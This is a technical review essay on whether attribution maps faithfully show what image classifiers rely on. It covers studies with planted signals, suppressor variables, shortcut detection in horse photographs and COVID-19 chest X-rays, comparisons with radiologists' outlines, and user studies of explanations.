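A network may ignore the planted signal if the original image still predicts the label. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, prevented this by reassigning the labels at random. They collected 1,200 photographs of each of several bird species and trained ResNet-34 networks from scratch on pairs of species. They altered the photographs in only one of the two randomly assigned classes, by blurring the border, darkening the centre, shifting the colours in a stripe, adding a stripe of noise or adding a small watermark.

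A network that ignored the alteration would be right about half the time. Of 100 networks, 70 were right more than 95% of the time, and the researchers used five methods to make attribution maps for those 70. They then added up the absolute values in each map and measured what share fell inside the region where the alteration could appear. This region included places where a watermark was absent, because its absence is evidence for the other class.

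Zhou and colleagues expected shares close to 100%, but no method reached this consistently. SHAP did best, averaging 69% when the region covered 40% of the image. A random map would score 40%. The maps usually detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. The researchers suggest that LIME, for example, can easily hide a watermark by masking it but can't create one where it is missing.

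The share is a strict measure. Suppose the region covers 5% of an image and its pixels get ten times as much credit as the others. Anyone would notice the bright patch, but its share is only

(0.05 × 10) / (0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 1) = 34%

The researchers also varied how visible the alteration was, and tracked the maps as each network became more accurate and so relied more on the alteration. Only SHAP maps of watermarks showed a clear trend with both visibility and accuracy.

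In a further experiment, they kept each original label with a probability r between 0.5 and 1, so that the birds themselves became partly informative. They used the Shapley value to calculate how the alteration and the birds should share the credit for the network's accuracy. Accuracy is 50% with neither, about 100% with the alteration or with both, and at most r with the birds alone. For r = 0.8, this gives

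- alteration: ½ × [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 0.8)] = 0.35
- birds: ½ × [(0.8 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0.15

The alteration should therefore get at least 70% of the credit. As r rose, SHAP maps followed the predicted decline for watermarks, but not for the other alterations. This is weaker evidence than the first experiment, because the calculation divides credit for the network's accuracy on a whole dataset, whereas a map explains one score for one image.

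### Planted backgrounds and mislabelled photographs

Backgrounds are a common shortcut. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted one in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* by placing every bird against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. A small convolutional network trained on these pictures distinguished empty skies from empty bamboo forests with 97% accuracy, so it could classify by background alone.

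The researchers compared maps from 15 methods with an ideal map that marked the background evenly and left out the animal. Thirteen methods had an SSIM between 0.44 and 0.70, but SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad scored below 0.08. The researchers then used a second ideal map, which weighted the background by each method's own map of the empty scene. All 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98 against this map, and the researchers concluded that the methods could identify the planted background.

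The second comparison is too easy to pass. An edge detector doesn't use the network, but its maps of the bamboo forest with and without a dog would match well because it would draw the same stems in both.

The first comparison has a different weakness. The 97% result shows that the background was enough for classification, but it doesn't show that the network ignored the animals. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the same data and found that it was also highly accurate with the animals alone. A map that marks the dog may therefore be right, although the comparison counts it as wrong.

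Adebayo and colleagues also planted labelling errors by swapping "dog" and "bird" for 10% of the training photographs. The maps for these photographs looked much like maps from a network trained with the right labels (SSIM 0.73 to 0.99). Maps are therefore a poor way to find labelling errors, but they may still be faithful, because a network can memorise the wrong label for a dog from the same face it would otherwise have used to recognise the dog.

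The 2020 study also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling image classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs with the network's predictions and attribution maps, and rated from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend the network for sale. The table gives the median ratings.

| Network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
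| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Trained with planted backgrounds | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Gradient and SmoothGrad maps seem to have made people more suspicious of the planted backgrounds, though opinions varied widely and some still recommended the network. Most said the map did not highlight what they expected. They rejected the network with wrong labels more firmly, but mainly because they could see its predictions were wrong.

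### Shortcuts the user does not know about

Anyone who saw the maps in the 2020 study could guess that the background was the problem. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether maps would help someone who did not know what to look for. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in one class of each of three datasets: hand X-rays sorted by bone age, knee X-rays and photographs of dog breeds.

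To check that the network used the signal, they took images without the signal that the network had not assigned to the planted class, added the signal, and counted how many switched to that class. If more than 85% switched, they treated the network as relying on the signal. For their control networks, they required that fewer than 10% switch for every signal and class.

They then compared each map of a tagged image with an ideal map that marked only the tag. The table gives the average SSIM.

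| Method | Bone age, network uses tag | Bone age, control | Dogs, network uses tag | Dogs, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

Guided backpropagation matched the ideal map best whether or not the network used the tag. For dogs, the control network's gradient maps matched the ideal map better than those of the network with the shortcut. A user who saw the tag highlighted therefore could not conclude that the network relied on it. All four methods had trouble highlighting the blurred background.

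There may be fewer false alarms than these numbers indicate. The ideal map is blank except at the tag, and SSIM treats two blank patches as a perfect match, so a mostly blank map can score well without marking the tag. The researchers calibrated the scale with pairs of random images and pairs of natural images, but not with blank maps. The tag could also change the control network's class score without changing the predicted class, and a faint mark on the tag would then be correct.

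If the user has only images without the tag, the maps have no tag to mark, so even a perfectly faithful map might not reveal the shortcut. The researchers compared maps from the two kinds of network on untagged bone X-rays. The SSIM was 0.75 for guided backpropagation and 0.35 to 0.39 for the other methods, which they classify as weak similarity. The maps differed, but a user normally has only one network and cannot make this comparison.

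Two hundred people then rated dog breed classifiers on the same five-point scale, half of them with a warning about possible shortcuts. Without any explanation, both groups gave the network with a shortcut a median rating of 4. With SmoothGrad maps, both gave it a 3, the middle of the scale, so the maps lowered people's confidence but did not lead them to reject the network. People rejected it only when they had received the warning and saw results from TCAV, which measures how strongly the class score responds to a concept that the user supplies. Their median rating was 2, compared with 3 for people who saw TCAV results without the warning.

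*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective* concludes that attribution maps can confirm a visible shortcut the user already suspects, if the user makes maps of images that contain it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts, and proposes a score for comparing how well different types of explanation do so.

### Birds with removable parts

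Planted signals need not be shortcuts. For *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) rendered cartoon birds of 50 invented species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. The software can remove any part and show what is behind it.

The researchers also removed random parts from half of the 50,000 training images. When an incomplete bird could belong to several species, they treated all of them as correct during training. A test image with a wing removed therefore stays within the training distribution, whereas the grey holes left by most deletion tests take an image outside it.

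They tested 24 combinations of network and explanation method on 500 images. For one of their scores, which they call correctness, they removed each part in turn and checked whether the parts whose removal lowered the logit most also got the most credit in the map. A score of 1 means the two rankings are the same, and 0.5 means they are unrelated.

| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
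|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Gradient × input | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.51 |

The methods found the important parts more reliably than they ranked them. A second score, completeness, measures whether the parts a map marks are enough to identify the bird, whether removing them changes the prediction, and whether the map leaves out irrelevant parts. Integrated gradients scored 0.86 to 0.95 for completeness, and LIME scored 0.86 to 0.91. LIME has no correctness score because Hesse and colleagues treated each pixel in its maps as either marked or unmarked.

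A third score measures whether maps for two different species mark the parts that belong to each species. Integrated gradients had the highest average over the three scores among the methods that the researchers applied to all three networks. A BagNet with its built-in map had the highest average of all.

The BagNet's correctness score was only 0.76, which corresponds to a rank correlation of 0.52. This is odd because its map shows exactly how much each patch contributes to the logit. One possible reason is that a BagNet's patches are 33 pixels wide, so some of the evidence from a beak may appear just outside the beak in the map. Another is that removing a part also changes what is visible behind it. A score well below 1 therefore does not prove that a map is unfaithful.

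The parts can also be redundant. The 9 tails and 6 pairs of wings make 54 combinations for 50 species, so the tail and wings often narrow the choice to one or two species. If the network recognises a bird from these, removing its beak may hardly affect the logit. The correctness score then favours maps that measure how much the logit drops when a part is removed over maps that measure the part's contribution in some other sense. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that the score assumes the network processes each part separately, which need not be true.

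### Small shapes on crowded backgrounds

In 2026, Domeniconi and colleagues tested whether maps can find much smaller signals by placing shapes on *Where's Waldo?* scenes. The six classes are filled and empty circles, squares and triangles. The shapes vary in colour, size, angle and position, and the test images use backgrounds that the networks did not see in training. Four networks, two older convolutional designs and two more recent ones, each classified about 99% of the test images correctly. The researchers took this as evidence that the networks used the shapes, but did not check by removing them.

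High accuracy shows that the networks used the shapes, since nothing else predicts the class, but not which pixels of the shapes they used. The researchers compared each map with an answer key that fills the shape's outline, using cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two are proportional. Suppose a network uses only a quarter of a triangle's pixels, all equally. A map that marks just those pixels scores √¼ = 0.5. A map that marks the whole triangle and an equal area of unused background scores 1/√2 = 0.71, so the less faithful map gets the higher score.

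The researchers made maps of these images with ten attribution methods, but only to test which evaluation measures agree with the answer key. ARCC, a new measure, agreed best. It combines ROAD with how small the map is and how little it changes when the method is reapplied to the image multiplied by the map. Unlike ROAD, ARCC depends on the relative sizes of a map's values. In one example, raising every value to the power of 1/8 left the ranking and the ROAD score of 0.71 unchanged, but lowered ARCC from 0.83 to 0.63.

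ARCC's lead may be partly due to the small size of the shapes, because ARCC gives small maps higher scores. When the researchers repeated the comparison on the FunnyBirds images, ARCC and ROAD did about equally well.

### Background that cancels noise

All these studies assume that a region matters to the network only if it helps to predict the class. But a region can be useful without carrying any information about the class on its own. Such a region is called a suppressor variable, and *XAI-TRIS* (2023) gives the example of background that shows the lighting in a photograph.

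Suppose an image has only two patches, an object and a background. The object's own brightness is +1 in class A and −1 in class B, and the background's is always 0. The lighting adds −2, 0 or +2 to both patches, equally often in each class.

| Lighting | Object patch in class A | Object patch in class B | Background patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | −1 | −3 | −2 |
| Normal | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Bright | 3 | 1 | 2 |

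The background has the same values in both classes, so a classifier that used it alone would be right only half the time. A classifier that used only the object could reach 67% accuracy, because the values −1 and 1 occur in both classes. But the object's value minus the background's is always +1 for class A and −1 for class B, so a network that computes this difference is always right.

An image from class A in bright light scores 3 − 2 = 1. Under marginal sampling, the background's replacement values average 0, which would give a score of 3, so prediction difference analysis gives the background 1 − 3 = −2 and the object +3. Conditional sampling can also give credit to the background. A class A image in normal light has an object value of 1, which could also come from class B in bright light. The average score over these two possibilities is 0, so the background gets 1 − 0 = +1.

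Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) analysed a similar problem with two normally distributed variables in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*. They derived formulas for a range of popular methods and found that most give the suppressor a non-zero attribution when the noise in the two variables is correlated. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), an earlier simulation study, found the same for SHAP, LRP and several other methods.

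*XAI-TRIS* extended the tests to images of tetrominoes, shapes made of four squares, on noisy backgrounds. It has one linear and three nonlinear classification tasks. In one version, the researchers smoothed the noise so that neighbouring pixels have similar noise. A network can then use the pixels next to a shape to estimate the noise inside it. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) used these images, along with brain scans containing artificial lesions, to study how to reduce the importance attributed to suppressors.

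These papers count attribution to a suppressor as a false positive. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) argues that such attribution makes explanations unsuitable for causal questions, because changing a suppressor need not affect the real condition that the model predicts. A doctor who saw the background highlighted might wrongly conclude that it was related to the disease.

A map of what the network uses should still mark the background. In the example, raising the background from 2 to 4 lowers the score from 1 to −1 and changes the predicted class to B. A map that left the background blank would hide this dependence. Crediting a suppressor misleads readers about the data but correctly shows what the network uses, so a benchmark that penalises it does not measure faithfulness to the network.

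The same problem affects some of the planted signals. One of the alterations by Zhou and colleagues darkens the centre of a photograph. A network can compare the centre with the unaltered border to tell a darkened centre from a naturally dark scene. The border can then contribute to the high accuracy as a suppressor, although Zhou and colleagues state that features outside the altered region cannot contribute. Some of the attribution outside that region may therefore be correct.

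Domeniconi and colleagues likewise treat any attribution to the background as an error because the background does not predict the shape. But an edge is a difference between neighbouring pixels, so a network that recognises triangles by their edges has to use some of the background pixels next to them.

### Planted signals and ordinary photographs

A planted signal is usually a single, reliable cue, whereas an ordinary photograph contains many weaker ones. Yang and Kim argue that a method that fails on this simpler problem will probably fail on harder ones too. This is plausible for errors in the method itself, such as tracing edges regardless of the network. But a planted signal can also be unusually hard to detect. A watermark may be too small for Grad-CAM's coarse grid, and LIME cannot separate a slight blur into its own region because the blur has no edges.

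Hesse and colleagues tried more realistic versions of their birds, with textured parts and photographs as backgrounds, and found that the results hardly changed. They still recommend testing methods on natural images as well.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that before developers examine a real network, they train similar networks on their own images with planted signals and check that the chosen attribution method finds those signals. This makes the test more like the application, but it covers only the signals that the developers thought of planting.

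No method did well on every test. Grad-CAM was among the best on pasted objects and on cartoon birds with VGG16, but did much worse on the birds with ResNet-50. Integrated gradients did well on the birds, but highlighted the pasted dog that did not change the logits. Guided backpropagation came closest to the ideal map of the hospital tag, but it did so even when the network did not use the tag. This fits the earlier evidence that it largely redraws the image.

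Four of the six studies included removal methods. All four used LIME, and the 2020 and 2026 studies also used KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that switches features off. The SHAP maps that did best on the altered bird photographs came from a different version, which uses gradients. Only the study on the cartoon birds included RISE. RISE's average correctness score over the three networks in the table was slightly higher than Grad-CAM's (0.69 against 0.67).

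None of the six studies tested prediction difference analysis, but its design suggests that it would do badly on some planted signals. Replacing the pixels in a 10 × 10 window removes only a small part of a blurred border, so the network can still detect the blur from the rest, and the map may be nearly blank.

The method might do better than LIME when the absence of a watermark is the evidence. Half of the images in Zhou and colleagues' watermark experiments had a watermark, so marginal sampling would sometimes insert part of one, or all of one if the window were large enough. This would lower the score for the class without watermarks, and the map would mark the place where the watermark was missing.

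## Medical scans, discovered shortcuts and human readers

In experiments with planted signals, researchers know which region the map should mark, but people who use maps in practice usually don't. They hope a map will reveal an unsuspected shortcut or show a doctor that a network has found the disease. A map can suggest which region to examine, but to confirm that the network uses that region, someone has to change it and see whether the prediction changes.

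### The tag on the horse photographs

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found such a shortcut in PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs with objects from 20 classes. They compared a deep network, pretrained on ImageNet, with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that computes fixed statistics of small image patches and passes them to a linear model. The two recognised horses almost equally well, with an average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

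Their attribution maps, made with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), were very different. The network's maps marked the horse and its rider, but on some photographs the Fisher vector classifier's maps mainly marked the lower left corner, which contained a small copyright tag. The researchers then found similar tags on about a fifth of the horse photographs. People had used the collection for almost a decade without noticing them.

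They tested the suggestion by editing the images. When they removed the tag from a photograph of a horse, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the classifier labelled the car as a horse. These edits show that the classifier used the tag, whether or not LRP is faithful.

The deep network did not have this shortcut, and its prediction barely changed when the tag was removed. That small change is better evidence than the network's map, because the researchers made the map with one of the LRP rules that Sixt and colleagues found to lose information about the class.

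Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. The Fisher vector classifier computes separate statistics for several areas of the image, so its linear model can easily give weight to a pattern in one corner. The deep network had already learned from the many animal images in ImageNet, most without such tags, and could reuse that knowledge.

The deep network also used a shortcut to classify aeroplanes. It needs square images, so the software padded the photographs by repeating the pixels at their borders, which usually added a strip of plain blue sky to photographs of aeroplanes. The researchers looked through maps for all 20 classes without noticing that the network used these strips. They found out only when they used software to group similar maps within each class. Changing the padding then strongly affected the network's output.

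In this case the maps contained the evidence, but people who looked at them one at a time missed it because a bright strip along one edge of a single map is easy to dismiss as noise. When the same strip appears across a whole group of maps, it is a pattern that needs explaining.

### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported that networks could detect the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks in the same way to find out what the networks relied on.

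The data made shortcuts likely because any consistent difference between the sources of the positive and negative X-rays predicted the label. The positive X-rays came from a collection of 408 images gathered from scientific articles and websites, and the negative ones from a collection of 112,120 images from a single American hospital. One consistent difference was the style of the laterality marker, the letter on an X-ray that marks the left or right side.

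The networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in Spain. Simpler models lost as much, and there was still a gap when only X-rays in which a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 were counted as positive. This suggested that the networks relied on shortcuts but did not show which ones.

DeGrave and colleagues made maps with Expected Gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many reference images. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they often highlighted the laterality markers, the edges of the image, the diaphragm or the outline of the heart. They also highlighted the shoulders in positive X-rays, where the shoulders tend to appear at the upper border.

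The researchers tested two of these suggestions by editing X-rays. They swapped the laterality markers between a positive and a negative image, and they moved the shoulders of a negative image into the top corners. As a control, they repeated each edit with 1,000 random patches of the same size. The last column of the table follows from the p-values they report.

| Edit | Change in log odds of COVID-19 | Random patches with a larger effect in the same direction |
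|---|---|---|
| Marker from the negative image placed on the positive one | −5.63 | 0 of 1,000 |
| Marker from the positive image placed on the negative one | +13.85 | 4 of 1,000 |
| Shoulders of a negative image moved to the top corners | +6.57 | 4 of 1,000 |

If these are natural logarithms, the marker from the positive image multiplied the odds of COVID-19 by about a million.

These tests avoid two weaknesses of deletion tests. They use replacement content from real X-rays instead of grey squares, and their control patches are the same size as the region under test, so neither the presence of an edit nor its size can explain the effect. However, the figures in the table come from only a few images, and the edits do not measure how much of the networks' overall accuracy came from each shortcut.

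A second method identified some of the same suspected shortcuts. The researchers trained generative networks, without using the classifiers, to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. These networks changed the lungs, but they also frequently added or removed laterality markers and altered the image borders. The classifiers usually assigned the altered X-rays to the new class. Attribution maps were therefore useful, but not the only way to find the shortcuts.

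Testing in another hospital would not have been enough either, because the difference in shoulder position also existed in the Spanish data. A network could use it there and still appear to work. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of the disease.

They also claim more for their maps than the mathematics supports. They write that methods like Expected Gradients are guaranteed to credit important pixels and not to credit unimportant ones. The second half is right for pixels that the network ignores. The first half fails even for a linear model, where a pixel with weight w and value x gets

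w × (x − average value in the reference images)

If the pixel happens to have the average value, it gets zero, however large its weight is.

Shortcuts are still a problem in this field. In 2025, *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* named them as a major reason why a review a year into the pandemic had found so few networks fit for clinical use. The paper adds that shortcuts also occur beyond COVID-19 and across network designs, and that more data does not necessarily help. It presents software that checks collections of X-rays for faults before anyone trains a network on them.

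Some shortcuts, such as differences in sharpness and contrast, have no location that a map could mark. In 2023, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* described networks that each detect one kind of shortcut. If such a network can distinguish the positive from the negative X-rays in a collection, the collection contains that shortcut. The networks detected sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an open collection of COVID-19 X-rays, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals.

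A network that relies on sharpness can measure it anywhere in the image, including the lungs. A faithful map might then mark the lungs without showing that the network used sharpness, and a doctor would probably find the map reassuring.

### Overlap with radiologists' outlines

Many medical studies compare the attribution map with radiologists' outline of the disease, instead of editing the image. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, did this for two collections of chest X-rays, one labelled for pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) and the other for pneumonia. They tested eight attribution methods, including Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and XRAI, which adds up the credit from integrated gradients by region.

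Their measure treats each pixel's value in the map as a prediction of whether that pixel lies inside the outline. Pixels with values above a threshold count as marked. Precision is the share of marked pixels that lie inside the outline, and recall is the share of the outlined area that is marked. Lowering the threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision. The score is the area under the curve of precision against recall across all thresholds, and a perfect map scores 1.

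For comparison, they trained networks specifically to locate the disease. They also used an "average mask", the average of all the outlines in the training and validation data. This mask is the same for every X-ray and doesn't depend on the classifier.

| Source of the map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |
| XRAI (best attribution method) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
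| Average mask | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Smoothed integrated gradients (worst method) | 0.024 | 0.160 |

XRAI was the only method that did significantly better than the average mask. Networks trained on outlines did better, as expected, because the classifiers had never seen an outline during training. The average mask is the more informative comparison. It can't explain any network's prediction, but it scores almost as well as the best method on pneumonia because the disease tends to appear in similar places.

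XRAI's result also shows that agreement with radiologists is weak evidence that a map shows what the network uses. XRAI agreed best with the radiologists, but when Arun and colleagues scrambled all the classifier's weights, its maps stayed more similar to the originals than maps of two different X-rays usually are. It was thus one of the methods that responded least to what the network had learned.

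A low score is just as hard to interpret. Doctors treat a pneumothorax with a chest tube, and much of the tube lies outside the outlined area. If the network recognises the disease by the tube, a faithful map marks the tube and gets a low score. Arun and colleagues mention this limitation.

They also marked a method down if it produced different maps for two separately trained networks. On the pneumothorax X-rays, the structural similarity (SSIM) between the two networks' maps ranged from 0.176 for SmoothGrad to 0.643 for XRAI. But two equally accurate networks may use different regions, in which case their maps should differ.

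*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compares seven attribution methods, using three types of network, with outlines drawn by two radiologists. The outlines mark ten kinds of finding, such as an enlarged heart or a lung lesion. A separate group of radiologists outlined the same findings to provide a human benchmark of how well one expert agrees with another.

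Two measures compared the maps with the radiologists' outlines. Intersection over union is the area that two outlines share divided by the total area they cover together. The hit rate is the share of images in which the brightest point of the map falls inside the radiologists' outline. One map for fluid around the lung had an intersection over union of only 0.078 but still counted as a hit.

Grad-CAM on a DenseNet generally did best, but its overlap was about a quarter lower than the human benchmark on average, and its hit rate was 29% lower. It did worst on lung lesions, with an overlap 76% lower. Its overlap exceeded the human benchmark for two of the ten findings, but its hit rate did not for any. The radiologists did not agree perfectly either, and their highest average overlap was 0.72, for an enlarged heart.

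The network was very good at detecting support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.969, meaning that it would score a random X-ray with a device higher than a random one without a device about 97% of the time. But the overlap was only 0.163 and the hit rate about 0.36.

The map's coarse grid could explain this result even if the network detected the devices from their own pixels. A Grad-CAM map has about 14 × 14 cells, and Saporta and colleagues enlarged it to the size of the X-ray, usually about 2,000 × 2,000 pixels, so each cell was about 143 pixels wide. If a vertical tube is 20 pixels wide and the map marks exactly the column of cells that contains it, the overlap is 20/143 = 0.14. The brightest point could also easily miss the tube. Saporta and colleagues also suspect the coarse grid, and they found less overlap for findings that were small, elongated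 or irregular in shape.

Overlap was also somewhat higher when the network was more confident, with a rank correlation of 0.285 over all findings. This may mean that maps are safer to use when the network makes a confident positive prediction. Size could also explain the correlation, since a large area of disease may be both easier to detect and easier for a map to overlap.

Saporta and colleagues explain why low overlap can't show whether the network or the attribution method is at fault. The table extends their argument to high overlap.

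| What the network uses | Map | Overlap with the outline |
|---|---|---|
| The disease | Faithful | High, if the map is fine enough |
| The disease | Unfaithful | Usually low, but high by luck |
| A shortcut elsewhere in the image | Faithful | Low |
| A shortcut elsewhere in the image | Unfaithful | Usually low, but high by luck |

In the second case, a hospital might reject a good network because of a bad map. In the third, the map works as intended because it reveals a shortcut. In the last, a bad network would look good by luck, which is plausible given how well the average mask did.

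Overlap therefore measures plausibility. To distinguish the cases, researchers could replace the outlined area with healthy tissue from another X-ray and record the class score, as DeGrave and colleagues did for the markers. If the score fell much more than it did for control patches, the network would be using the diseased area, and a map that left it out would be wrong.

How well maps agree with doctors can also depend on where the images come from. Doctors look for signs of glaucoma, which damages the optic nerve, in particular sectors of the optic disc. In 2023, *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* found that maps for the glaucoma class mostly marked the upper and lower sectors, in line with medical criteria. On images from other sources, this agreement disappeared, even when the networks' accuracy fell only slightly. Either the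 networks used different regions on the new images or the maps became less faithful.

*Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* (2025) reports a radiologist's ratings of 150 Grad-CAM maps of a 3D ResNet, 50 from each of three collections of scans. Only 37 maps marked a slice that contained the lesion, and none accurately marked the lesion's core. The maps are too inaccurate for a doctor to use to locate a lesion, but as in the earlier work, the ratings don't show whether the network depended on the lesion.

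*Saliency-Bench*, a benchmark from the same year, likewise combines two aims. It describes evaluation as testing whether attribution methods highlight the regions that influence the prediction, "aligning the model's rationale with human reasoning". A method can't achieve both aims if the network classifies images differently from a person.

### Pixels that mean nothing to people

*Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) examined how often this happens with common convolutional networks on standard image collections. The researchers searched each image for a small set of pixels that was enough for a confident prediction with the rest hidden. They use the term overinterpretation when a network classifies an image confidently from regions that contain nothing a person would recognise as meaningful. For example, a cancer detector might make a diagnosis from the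 pixels of a ruler alone.

The search did not favour sets that look sensible to people, because the aim was to report what the network used. Many attribution methods favour such sets, though not always by design. Prediction difference analysis averages over windows, Grad-CAM enlarges a coarse grid, and RISE uses large masks. If a network depends on scattered pixels, these methods will merge them into a smooth patch, which is likely to look more sensible than the pixels the network used.

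It is less certain that a network uses the same pixels when it sees the whole photograph. An image with most of its pixels hidden is unlike the images the network was trained on, and a search through many sets of pixels can find some that work only because the other pixels are missing. Hooker and colleagues found that scattered pixels carry information about the class, but a network trained on whole photographs can hardly use a random tenth of the pixels, so the sets that the search finds are exceptional.

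In the overinterpretation paper, hiding random parts of the input during training led to sufficient sets with more meaningful content. This training gets networks used to missing pixels, so the result suggests that some of the strange sets arose from the way the networks reacted to missing pixels. Combining several networks had a similar effect, although it does not get any of them more used to missing pixels. This suggests that another part of the problem came from quirks that each network had learned on its own. Neither remedy removed the problem completely.

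The search is useful in practice even if the sets don't fully describe how the network classifies whole photographs, because the number of pixels in a sufficient set often indicated whether the network had classified the image correctly.

These results make it even harder to judge a map by eye. A speckled map may be noisy, or it may correctly show that the network depends on scattered pixels. The method may also have smoothed away pixels that mattered, leaving a clean but inaccurate map of the object. *AttributionLab* (2023) says it is confirmation bias to trust a map because it marks the object, but still considers human inspection useful for debugging. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021), which is about language models, lists comparison with human annotations as an evaluation method that rests on faulty logic.

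Experts can also misjudge attribution maps. Arun and colleagues cite a study in which eye specialists rated guided backpropagation highly as an explanation method, although its maps depend very little on the class.

### Do maps help people make better decisions?

A map could be useful to people even if nobody can establish that it is faithful. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) tested whether maps helped people classify images together with a network. The images came from ImageNet and Stanford Dogs, a collection of dog breed photographs, and some had been altered to mislead the network.

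Overall, maps were no more effective than showing people the most similar images from the training data. When classifying dog breeds, people who worked with the network and saw the maps did worse than the network alone. This can happen when people reject right answers. Suppose a network is right about 80 of 100 photographs, and a person decides whether to accept each answer. If the person rejects 10 of the 20 wrong answers but also rejects 15 right ones, only 75 of the decisions are correct.

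Even a faithful map may not help a person judge whether the network is right. Norwich and Norfolk terriers look much alike, but the Norwich has upright ears and the Norfolk has folded ones. If a network mistakes a Norfolk for a Norwich because of the ears, a faithful map marks the ears, but it might mark them the same way for a correct answer. A person who doesn't know the breeds can't tell from the map that the network is wrong, but a few training photographs of Norwich terriers would show what the ears should look like.

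Nguyen and colleagues also found that the maps' results on automatic tests correlated poorly with how well people and the network did together. This may be because the automatic tests don't measure faithfulness well, which would fit the tests' conflicting results, or because faithfulness isn't what people need for this task.

*HIVE* (2021), a set of studies with nearly 1,000 participants, gives some support to the second reason. It tested Grad-CAM and three networks with built-in explanations, BagNet, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. The last two compare parts of the image with typical parts of training images. The explanations made people trust predictions more, even when the predictions were wrong, and did not help people tell right predictions from wrong ones. BagNet's maps are exact by design, so unfaithful maps can't be the only cause.

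*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes *HIVE* for asking people for fine-grained ratings of vague concepts, because such ratings are unreliable. It also criticizes *HIVE* for hiding some of the numbers that ProtoPNet and similar networks use to reach their decisions, and for showing the typical parts separately for each class. The last two objections apply only to the networks that compare parts, so they don't affect the results for Grad-CAM and BagNet.

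Doctors may not benefit from maps either. Arun and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which doctors graded images for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, with a network's help. The doctors did no better with both the network's predictions and maps than with the predictions alone.

Whether maps help seems to depend on the task. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) ran experiments with 1,150 participants in three realistic scenarios. They judged people's understanding of a system by whether they could predict what it would do. How much a given attribution method helped varied widely between scenarios. In the trials with planted shortcuts, maps made people somewhat more suspicious of a faulty network but often did not lead them to reject it.

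Colin and colleagues conclude that improving the scores of existing methods is not enough and that people also need other kinds of information. One option is the diagram of several sufficient sets described earlier, which helped people predict a network's response, while single heat maps did not.
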